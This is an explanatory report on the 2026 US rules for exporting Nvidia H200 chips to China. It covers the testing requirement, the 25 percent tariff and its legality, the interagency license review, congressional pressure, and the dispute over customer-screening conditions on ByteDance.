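Such signs are common among China's large technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations names Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek as likely buyers with documented ties to the military and security services. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, but the certification does not cite that list, so Tencent's presence on it does not automatically bar a sale. Officials would have to decide whether Tencent met the regulation's definition of a military end user.

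CNAS doubts that the distinction between civilian and military buyers is meaningful in China. It cites research from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the entities winning multiple AI-related contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS also fears that buyers could transfer the chips to others within China, and it recommends that BIS require technology to verify the chips' location, which the rule does not do.

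### The laboratory test

Before every shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. It checks the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware. It can test a representative sample of a batch. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave the country.

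The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory must not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". Every exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another.

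In December the White House had described this step as a security review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the testing would verify the product's "performance and security". The BIS rule mentions only technical capabilities and functions. Testing those could show that a chip was faster than its data sheet, but not who was going to use it. Nvidia had been selling the H200 since 2024 and its specifications were well known, so the test's main practical effect was to bring the chips to the United States.

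### Through US customs

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia would still need a US license to ship the chips straight from Taiwan to China, because American controls also cover foreign-made goods with enough American content. BIS would still presume denial for those shipments. To get case-by-case review, Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States, have them tested and then export them to China.

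Chinese companies' data centers abroad do not qualify. According to Morgan Lewis, an application involving a Singapore customer with a Chinese parent company, for example, would still face a presumption of denial. Gibson Dunn notes that BIS did not explain this restriction, but the restriction addresses a concern American AI executives raised in December about Chinese competitors running H200s abroad. The drawback, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is that all the licensed chips will end up inside China, where companies can use them for AI training and other sensitive work.

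Trump signed the matching tariff on 14 January. White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) is a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that the commerce secretary finds to threaten national security. It imposes a 25 percent duty on chips in two narrow ranges:

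| TPP | Memory bandwidth | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | MI325X |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the chips, though the proclamation it accompanies does not. The H100 is not covered because its memory is too slow for the first range.

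Almost all imports for use in the United States are exempt from the tariff. The exemptions cover data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, the public sector and anything else the commerce secretary adds. A data center counts only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so on a strict reading, chips for a smaller one might be subject to the tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

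Mayer Brown notes that a company importing these chips and selling them to any foreign customer, not only a Chinese one, would owe the tariff. Gibson Dunn gives the example of an American manufacturer that imports the chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers abroad. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules this out. That could discourage the domestic manufacturing that the tariff is meant to promote.

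Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) points to temporary import bonds as a possible way around the duty. These bonds let goods enter duty-free for testing if they leave again within a set time. Nvidia evidently did not count on this. It told investors in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual report, that any H200 shipped under the new program would be subject to the 25 percent tariff.

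IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, or 0.13 percent of a year's federal tax revenue. That is the duty on a million H200s priced at $27,000 each.

### Why the government used a tariff

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license application, and the Constitution's Export Clause prohibits taxes on exports. But Section 232 allows the president to impose duties on imports. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggests the tariff may be a way to collect the 25 percent without violating the ban on fees.

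The choice of statute mattered because the Supreme Court held on 20 February that the president could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had used for many of his other tariffs. The court observed that Section 232 does authorize duties.

That did not settle whether this tariff is lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis written for Congress in March, finds grounds for challenging it under all three laws. Section 232 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security. The commerce secretary found that the United States relied too heavily on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts nearly every chip that Americans import for their own use. It falls mainly on chips that would not have entered the country if BIS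 had not required them to be tested there. Trump had also announced the 25 percent share on 8 December, two weeks before the secretary sent him the report meant to justify it.

The ban on fees raises a similar problem. No court appears to have interpreted it, but a payment can be "in connection with" a license application even if customs officers collect it. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the government has only moved collection from the licensing office to customs. Dong is a former litigator who works for a legal group focused on safe technology. On the Export Clause, she relies on cases in which the Supreme Court judged a tax by how it worked in practice, not by its name. In one, the court struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages because insurance was an integral part of exporting.

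The Congressional Research Service notes that the tariff might apply to a few chips imported for domestic use, and that chips made in the United States would not be subject to it even if they went to China. Both points make the tariff look more like an ordinary import duty, which helps the government because courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs. The government would have more trouble defending the charge as payment for a service. Such a fee should roughly match the service provided, but this one depends on the value of the chips, and the exporter already pays the laboratory separately.

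Dong's case seems stronger on the substance, since the administration created the import that it taxes. But somebody has to sue, and Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, because if a court struck down the charge, the government might be unwilling to grant licenses at all. Dong thinks that rival chipmakers, cloud providers, American AI companies and customers facing delays could show that the licenses harmed them. States that tax Nvidia's profits might also be able to sue. By late March the Congressional Research Service mentioned only one related case, in which two Nvidia shareholders had asked a Delaware court to give them access to company records, but not to stop the arrangement.

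### What the rule leaves to each license

An exporter that provides all nine certifications qualifies for a review, but BIS and the other departments can still refuse the license or attach conditions that are not in the rule.

The administration can also change the rule at any time or approve exports above the cap, so CNAS calls it a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast, who compared chip exports to missile sales, which Congress reviews. According to Mayer Brown, the bill would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could issue a license for advanced chips to China. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

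The rule left important terms open. It limits the total number of H200s that China can receive but not the number that any one company can buy, though officials later added a per-company limit to licenses. It requires a description of the customer's screening procedures but does not specify what they must include. Officials had to settle such terms license by license, and the departments disagreed on how strict to be.

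## Late January to early February 2026: the State Department asks for tougher conditions

At the start of February, the US government was still reviewing license applications for the H200. According to the Financial Times, the Commerce Department had finished its part of the review and the State Department was asking for tougher restrictions. State could do this because Commerce issues export licenses but does not review the applications alone.

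### How an application moves between departments

President Bill Clinton set the procedure in Executive Order 12981, which he signed on 5 December 1995. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), lets the departments of State, Defense and Energy review any export license application that Commerce receives. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (available on govinfo), but only as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind officials. The binding version, with the same deadlines, is in *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations.

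Once BIS registers an application in its electronic system, it has nine days to check the application and send it to the other departments with its own analysis and recommendations, which can include proposed conditions. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If a department doesn't reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

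When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which consists of officials from all four. Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, considers their recommendations and decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote, then to the Export Administration Review Board, where the department heads vote, and finally to the president. Commerce chairs both the advisory committee and the review board.

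The regulations allow 90 days for an application to be settled or reach the president, and the individual limits add up to exactly that:

| Step | Days allowed | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| State, Defense and Energy make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
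| The head of a dissenting department appeals | 5 | 74 |
| The Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| The head of a dissenting department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

A license can take much longer than 90 days because the clock often stops. It stops while the applicant gathers information a department has asked for. It can stop while the government checks that a foreign customer is genuine and reliable, or while State seeks assurances from the customer's government about how the goods will be used. If the applicant agrees to the delay, the clock also stops while the applicant considers conditions BIS has proposed.

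The regulations do not specify what happens if the applicant asks for different conditions. But the other departments may have agreed to the license only because of the original conditions, so BIS would presumably have to consult them again before weakening any. Before refusing a license, BIS must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and BIS can pause the clock while the applicant negotiates changes and gets its foreign customer to agree to them.

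A company can do little about a missed deadline, because Clinton's order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. BIS itself seems to treat at least one of the deadlines loosely. According to its *Operating Committee (OC)*, the chair announces decisions within 14 days "on average".

### What the Financial Times reported

On 3 February the Financial Times reported that the H200 sales were waiting for a national security review (summarized by Reuters in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, Tanna and Mishra 2026). The Commerce Department had completed its analysis, but the State Department was pushing for tougher restrictions that would make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that undermined US security. Chinese customers were not ordering until they knew whether licenses would be available and on what conditions.

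The Financial Times attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither State nor Nvidia immediately answered Reuters' questions, sent outside business hours. Public statements support parts of the account. Huang had said the week before that the license was being finalized. *Trump Approved Nvidia's H200 China Chip Sales* (Sen, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors on 3 February that her company was also waiting for licenses. The delay was therefore not limited to Nvidia. Lutnick told Congress later that month that Commerce had worked out the terms with State.

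Much less is known about what State asked for, because neither Reuters' summary nor Sen's describes any specific condition and State did not publish its proposals. It is also unclear who in the department was pressing for them. Secretary of State Rubio had opposed selling Blackwell chips in October, but neither summary mentions him. The summaries also do not give the positions of Defense and Energy, so it is unclear whether either department supported State.

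License applications are normally confidential, but senior members of Congress can demand to see them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Warren used this power to request information on the chip sales, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under*, from Meeks's office. Later, on 19 November, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, publicly released information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

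### What tougher conditions could achieve

The State Department's difficulty was that a Chinese buyer could pass chips on after they arrived, or could be a shell company acting for someone else, as Tang and Tran pointed out in February. American officials would also struggle to audit the January rule's safeguards inside China.

Tracking the chips' location would probably have achieved little for the H200. Nvidia had developed software that could report which country a chip was in, but it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. Early versions of this technology could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That might be enough to show that a chip had left China, but not that an internet company had given it to a military institute in the same city.

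The remaining option was to put more requirements on the customer. Tang and Tran's working group discussed export conditions that would require a data center outside the United States to screen its users, keep the chips at approved locations and submit to audits. Members generally thought this "quite doable" in principle. It would be harder in China, where an American auditor would depend on the customer's cooperation and probably on the government's.

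Tang and Tran warned that closer monitoring would increase Beijing's worries about foreign intelligence gathering and give Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips. If the sales were meant to keep those companies dependent on Nvidia, State's conditions could defeat that purpose.

McGuire told the Financial Times that the risks behind State's concerns were "real and significant", but he does not think better conditions would remove them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) reports that he would ban all exports of AI chips to China. Even imperfect conditions, however, might make diversion riskier for a large company that wanted to keep buying.

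### How State could delay a sale the president had announced

Trump had not spelled out the security conditions he promised in December, so State Department officials could ask for stricter ones and still claim to be carrying out his policy. Recommending refusal would have been harder, because they would have had to give legal grounds for opposing a sale the president had publicly approved.

State had no veto, only one of four votes on each of the appeal bodies. Clinton's order also named a fifth member, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which no longer exists. State would need two other departments to vote with it to win, and if it lost, its last appeal would be to Trump. But even a department that loses every appeal can cause delay, because after the 30-day review, a dispute that goes all the way to the president can last another 51 days, not counting pauses. Lutnick and Rubio would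 have to handle the later stages personally, so Commerce had good reason to negotiate over the wording first. It isn't known whether this dispute reached the Operating Committee.

Commerce could also overrule the other departments and wait to see if they appealed. It seems to have become more willing to do so later in the year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a November report by The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that Kessler, the head of BIS, had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

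The review was not especially slow in early February by the standards of the procedure. Even if BIS had registered an application on 8 December, the day of Trump's announcement, 3 February would have been day 57, and the 90 days would have run out on 8 March at the earliest. Reuters wrote that the sales were "in limbo", and for Nvidia they were, but Trump had announced them unusually early, before officials had settled the conditions.

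### Pressure from Congress

Many members of Congress also wanted tougher conditions, or no sales at all. On 12 January, the day before BIS posted its rule, a group of House members wrote to Lutnick to oppose the decision (Office of Representative Amo, 2026). Like the senators who had written in December, they cited the smuggling prosecution and questioned the legality of the government's 25 percent share. They added that the share created a "perverse incentive", since the government would earn more by approving more chips than was safe.

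The House members asked whether Commerce had consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies about the effect on national security, and how it would keep the chips away from organizations connected to the Chinese military. They wanted answers by 27 January, a week before the Financial Times reported that State was pressing for tougher restrictions.

Lawmakers and expert witnesses criticized the rule at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 January, the day after BIS posted it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes Mast as saying that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. Pottinger, one of the witnesses, argued that the chip shortage was hurting China, citing a Chinese scientist who thought the gap with the United States might be widening.

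Mast had introduced his AI Overwatch Act on 18 December. Under the original text, in U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the 30 days' notice to Congress would include a copy of the license application, showing how many chips it covered, who would use them and what conditions applied. BIS would also have to certify three things:

- The chips would not help China's military, intelligence or surveillance services. BIS would have to explain how the license conditions ensured this.
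- American customers would still be able to get all the chips they wanted, and there would be enough high-bandwidth memory to make them.
- The export would not reduce the American lead over China in total installed computing power.

The last certification would be hard to make truthfully for any large H200 sale, because almost any export to China narrows that lead. The first would require BIS to defend to Congress the kind of conditions it was then discussing privately with the State Department.

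The committee amended the bill on 21 January. Khawam explains that the new version divided chips into two groups. Congress would review licenses for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but BIS would have to refuse all licenses for more powerful chips, including the top Blackwell models. To keep Nvidia from designing another H20, BIS would also have to refuse licenses for less powerful chips that met the bill's lower thresholds if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026.

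The bill would also cancel any licenses already issued for these chips. BIS could not issue new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would put important security requirements from the January rule into law. BIS could then no longer drop them by changing its own regulations.

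During the 30 days, Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. This would rarely work, since the president could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under the law on which Mast modeled his bill, and none has stopped a sale. The informal part of the arms sales process is more useful, because officials show Congress a proposed sale in advance and a senior committee member can put it on hold while they negotiate. A similar practice might have developed for chips, but the bill did not require it.

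The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted against it and a third, Darrell Issa, voted present. Issa said Congress was "not a good regulator" and wanted it to review applications early in the process so that its review would not delay production. Meeks would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright, but supported the bill because it would delay them.

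The committee was somewhat more divided over the H200 than the lopsided vote suggests. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling the chip to China endangered national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Republicans were willing to demand a say over the licenses but not to condemn Trump's decision to allow them.

The administration was also divided on the bill. Sacks opposed it and endorsed a social media post that called it a restriction on the president's authority. But Mast said the administration had given technical help with the amended version. In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in very similar words, and two made the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed the bill, but Khawam found no confirmation that the company was involved.

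The bill's prospects in the full House depended heavily on the majority leader, Steve Scalise, who had not taken a position, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Mast kept campaigning for the bill. On 3 February, the day of the Financial Times report, he told a technology industry event that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). State reportedly wanted something similar, though there is no evidence that it was acting because of pressure from Congress.

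## February 2026: Nvidia disputes the know-your-customer condition on the ByteDance license

Reuters reported on 4 February that Nvidia had not accepted the conditions already offered for a license to sell H200s to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI companies. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that the State Department wanted tougher conditions. Reuters' source singled out the know-your-customer (KYC) condition, which requires checking who will use the chips, including over the internet, and keeping barred users out.

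### Nvidia's objection

Freifeld (2026), in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, attributes the details to one person familiar with the matter. According to this person, the US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the license. That would have been around 21 January, roughly a week after the new rule took effect. Nvidia had not agreed to the KYC condition as then drafted, or to some other, unspecified conditions. Two more people confirmed only that Nvidia was negotiating over licenses for Chinese companies in general. Because Trump had approved the sales, the sources still expected them to go ahead once officials had dealt with the security concerns. A longer version of the story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that one source thought some chips would probably reach China by the time Trump met Xi in April.

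This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the department normally sends draft conditions to the applicant only after the other departments have agreed to them. If officials followed that practice, State had accepted a draft by late January. It may then have pushed for tougher restrictions in response to changes Nvidia wanted, or on other customers' licenses, but neither report confirms either explanation.

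Nvidia told Reuters that it was an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson said. The company called KYC important but said "KYC is not the issue". Nvidia argued that the conditions had to be "commercially practical" for American companies to sell anything, or the market would keep moving to foreign alternatives.

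Nvidia was largely right that it was an intermediary. ByteDance would run the data centers and decide who could log in, so Nvidia could promise little without ByteDance's agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a section of the export regulations, requires an applicant to tell its customers and end users which license conditions apply to them. According to the copy on the legal website Chan Robles, the licensee must do this in writing and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment.

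But under the same regulations, the license holder is responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. If the license required Nvidia to ensure that ByteDance screened its users, rather than requiring ByteDance to do so directly, Nvidia would be responsible for what a foreign company did in its own data centers. Neither side published the draft, so it is only a guess that Nvidia was objecting to such wording.

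Nvidia would have had reason to dispute the condition. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), written testimony to Congress later that month by the head of export enforcement at BIS, mentions a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management. Exyte had failed to prevent transfers of goods within a country to companies on the Entity List. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a sale of 10,000 H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the maximum would be $540 million.

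Nvidia's claim that KYC was not the issue is harder to reconcile with Reuters' source. The company may have been more concerned about the unnamed conditions, or it may have accepted screening in principle but not the way officials wanted it done. In January it praised the plan to offer the H200 to "approved commercial customers, vetted by the Department of Commerce", as quoted in Star Tribune's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Under that plan the government vets the buyer, but a KYC condition also makes the buyer vet its own customers, which is a much larger job for a company that rents out computing power.

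### How strict must the screening be?

The January rule did not settle this. In the rule's preamble, its explanatory introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the Chinese recipient would use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The binding text omits that word and requires the exporter to obtain a description of the recipient's procedures and submit it to BIS. It does not mention identity documents, checks on who owns a customer, record-keeping or audits. An exporter could meet this requirement by accurately describing weak procedures, although officials could then refuse the license.

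Lawyers interpreted the required compliance procedures differently. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Covington, write in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* that the procedures must be "sufficiently robust" to keep barred users out. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists "rigorous" procedures among the things an exporter must certify, as if the preamble were binding. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said only that the buyer must have adopted compliance procedures that included customer screening.

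A cloud company could not tell from any of this what it had to do. The license had to set the actual standard, which helps explain how Nvidia could welcome the rule in January and resist the conditions a few weeks later.

### Renting out the chips

ByteDance trains its own AI models and also rents computing power to other companies. The rule treats these two activities differently, and its requirements for the rental business are probably heavier than they first appear. BIS may have interpreted the rule more leniently than its literal wording, and the conditions drafted for ByteDance could have been looser or stricter than the rule.

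A company like ByteDance might want to rent some of its H200s to a Chinese startup, which would run its own software on them. This is called infrastructure as a service. Nvidia must give BIS a list of intended remote users that covers those in China and those with a Chinese parent company. A Chinese cloud provider would therefore have to give Nvidia the names of nearly all the customers it expected to use the chips, and Nvidia would pass them to the US government.

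The rule calls for this list with the application but does not explain what happens when a new cloud customer signs up after the chips arrive. A license might require BIS to approve each new customer, or it might let the provider send an updated list every few months. Case-by-case approval would be close to unworkable for a business whose customers expect to start computing the day they open an account. Nvidia may have had this problem in mind when it complained that the terms had to be commercially practical.

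The provider would also have to keep out military users and companies on US blacklists. Nvidia must verify that the provider or its cloud customers comply with this ban, which could make it responsible for the startup as well as for ByteDance. Nvidia might have no contract with the startup and no way to inspect its accounts.

### Models trained on the chips

Two clauses cover models trained on H200s and apply if the recipient or an end user offers infrastructure as a service, as ByteDance does.

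The first clause concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on other chips. Nvidia must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on the H200s to users the license did not already name, or without the bureau's permission. A strict official could read the "or" as requiring both that the license name the users and that the bureau give permission, but Flanagan and colleagues take it to mean that either would be enough.

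The second clause forbids giving barred parties remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. BIS did not define "algorithm" in the clause, but it presumably includes a finished AI model. If ByteDance trained a chatbot on H200s and offered it to the public, it would have to stop an army unit from signing up, even if the chatbot ran on Huawei chips, because the clause depends on which chips were used for training. A company with millions of users would find it very difficult to keep barred parties out without checking each user's identity and employer.

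Neither clause would cover a model trained on other chips and only run on H200s. But the rule separately bars military users from remote access to H200s, and it is unclear whether sending a question to a chatbot that runs on them counts as remote access.

The weight clause raises a bigger problem for companies that release their models openly, because they cannot know who will download the weights. Read literally, the clause would require ByteDance to get permission from BIS, a US agency, before publishing any model it trained on H200s.

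A more lenient reading is that "transfer" to an "end user" means handing the weights to a particular recipient. American export regulations generally do not restrict information that is already public, so officials might have considered publication a separate matter. But BIS had explicitly exempted open models before. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued under President Biden, restricted exports of powerful models' weights but exempted weights that were public, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. King & Spalding notes that the rule also excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

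The H200 clause has neither exemption, so it would apply even to a small model trained on a few chips. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in 2025 but had not formally rescinded it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). Officials writing the H200 clause could therefore have copied that rule's model exemption, but did not. This is only weak evidence for the literal reading, because they may not have thought about open models.

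The clause also would not prevent a Chinese lab that trained only its own models and rented nothing out from publishing the weights. But BIS's preamble includes AI training and inference under infrastructure as a service, so a lab that sold online access to its models might still count as a provider.

### The DeepSeek example

Moolenaar had already raised the problem of open models in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) published. He used DeepSeek as his example. DeepSeek appeared to be an ordinary civilian research lab and was on no American blacklist when Nvidia's engineers were helping it get more out of its H800 chips. Moolenaar cited later research on Chinese procurement records, which found that military institutions, including hospitals and mobilization planning offices, had begun to use DeepSeek's models. The company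 had released those models with open weights.

DeepSeek did not have to give the military any chips for this to happen, and screening its cloud customers would not have prevented it, because anyone could download the models. Moolenaar asked Commerce for guidance that would reliably prevent barred users from gaining this kind of access, and for a briefing by 13 February. He thought strict enforcement was essential even if it stopped all H200 exports to China.

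Nvidia replied that China made more than enough chips of its own for its military, "with millions to spare". In the statement, as reproduced by 3DTested, Nvidia also argued that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. This doesn't answer Moolenaar's main point, that the military could use a model trained on American chips without having the chips. The claim of "millions to spare" is also doubtful. According to McGuire, public estimates of Huawei's 2026 output were at most about a million AI chips. The military may well need only a small share of those, though.

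### Could anyone check?

Nvidia could satisfy much of the rule by collecting ByteDance's assurances, unless the license required independent checks. Under the rule, Nvidia "obtains" a description of the screening procedures, gets the list of remote users from the customer or another party that knows them, and "verifies" the cloud and model-weight terms "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". The ultimate consignee here is ByteDance, the party in China that finally receives the chips.

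ByteDance could probably do a fair amount of the screening. Tang and Tran point out that cloud providers already measure each customer's usage to bill for it, and can cut off access in real time. A provider would have records of which account used the H200s and for how long. Those records would be less helpful if a military institute rented the chips through an intermediary. ByteDance would also hold the records itself, and neither Nvidia nor BIS could easily tell whether they were complete.

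The model-weight clause is harder to check. A company can copy weights over an ordinary network, and the file does not show which chips were used to train the model. ByteDance could also have trained a model in good faith on both H200s and other chips, and the rule does not specify how to treat the result.

CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Chinese cloud companies to screen and report customers when doing so conflicts with Communist Party directives, especially since Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it applies even to a company that has excellent procedures and means to follow them.

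IAPS is more worried about detection and leverage. It doubts that BIS could detect a transfer of model weights inside a Chinese network or find out who was really using the chips remotely. Nvidia cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and IAPS argues that a buyer that already has hundreds of thousands of chips has little to fear from losing the next order. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Commerce has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false. That would reduce Nvidia's legal risk in practice but also make the certification less useful.

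BIS has some experience inspecting customers in China. Its officers visit companies to confirm that American goods are where they should be and are used as intended. For more than two years the Chinese government did not allow these checks. In October 2022 BIS announced it could move a company to the Entity List if a check did not take place within 60 days, and it completed over 130 checks in China in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

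So threats to cut off supplies can work, at least when companies want to keep buying. IAPS's objection is strongest if Nvidia delivers everything at once. Officials could keep more leverage by licensing smaller batches and making each depend on inspections of the last. But inspectors can count chips in a data center much more easily than they can identify remote users.

BIS also has trouble following up on the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or roughly one for every 14,600. Ninety-nine were still open in the bureau's system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

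The ratio makes the H200 problem look worse than it is, because most of those exports were very different from a large shipment of AI chips, and BIS could concentrate on a few big buyers. The backlog is more worrying because it suggests even the checks BIS considered important could go unfinished. At a hearing on 24 February, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the bureau had only 11 officers doing such checks abroad. Peters replied that new funding would pay for more and that he had not yet seen evidence of long Chinese delays (IANS, 2026).

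Supporters of the rule mostly defended its terms without explaining how officials would verify compliance. At the House hearing in January, Brian Mast called the KYC provisions "significant" and pointed to the controls on remote access, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Bill Huizenga, a fellow Republican, also liked the rule but said it would be only as good as the government's willingness to enforce it. Pottinger said at the same hearing that the ban on military use would be very difficult, "if not impossible", to enforce, Nextgov reports.

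At another hearing that day, a Democrat asked Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, about nuclear weapons design and military logistics. Kratsios answered that China already had chips that could do such work, according to The Star. If he was right, a failure of the KYC condition would do less harm, but there was also less reason to require the condition, which the administration was insisting on.

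### Lutnick's answer

At a congressional hearing on 10 February, Lutnick said that Nvidia "must live with" the license terms, which he described as "very detailed" and said Commerce had worked out with the State Department. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, by Alper and Lawder, covers his remarks and also cites Reuters' report from the previous week that Nvidia had not agreed to the conditions.

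Lutnick's answer suggests that Commerce and State had settled their differences, or at least that Commerce no longer wanted to reopen the terms for Nvidia's sake. He did not address Nvidia's argument that its customers also had to accept the terms. Even if he refused to change the license, ByteDance could still decline to hand over a list of its cloud customers or to buy chips on conditions it disliked.

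Lawmakers also asked Lutnick about the American pledge, part of the October truce, to suspend the export rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year. He said the "complex relationship" with China was a matter for Trump and the secretary of state, and mentioned China's use of rare earths and magnets as a weapon. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions on how they used the H200, he again deferred to Trump.

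## January and February 2026: why Chinese buyers placed no orders

Chinese internet companies told Nvidia in December 2025 that they wanted far more H200s than it had in stock. But at the end of January, Huang said that Nvidia had not received any purchase orders from China. The US government had not yet issued a license, and the Chinese government had told companies not to buy the chip unless they had to.

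### How many chips the buyers wanted

Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) gives the highest figure for demand, reporting on 31 December that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, including about 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor.

At the reported price of about $27,000 each, 2 million chips would cost $54 billion. Huang had estimated the whole Chinese data-center market at $50 billion for 2025, and the January rule would cap exports at roughly 1 million H200s. So the 2 million figure probably reflects what companies wanted to buy rather than what they had committed to buy.

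Other figures were lower. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia expected orders for more than 1 million chips, according to AzVision's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order over 200,000 once Beijing agreed, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

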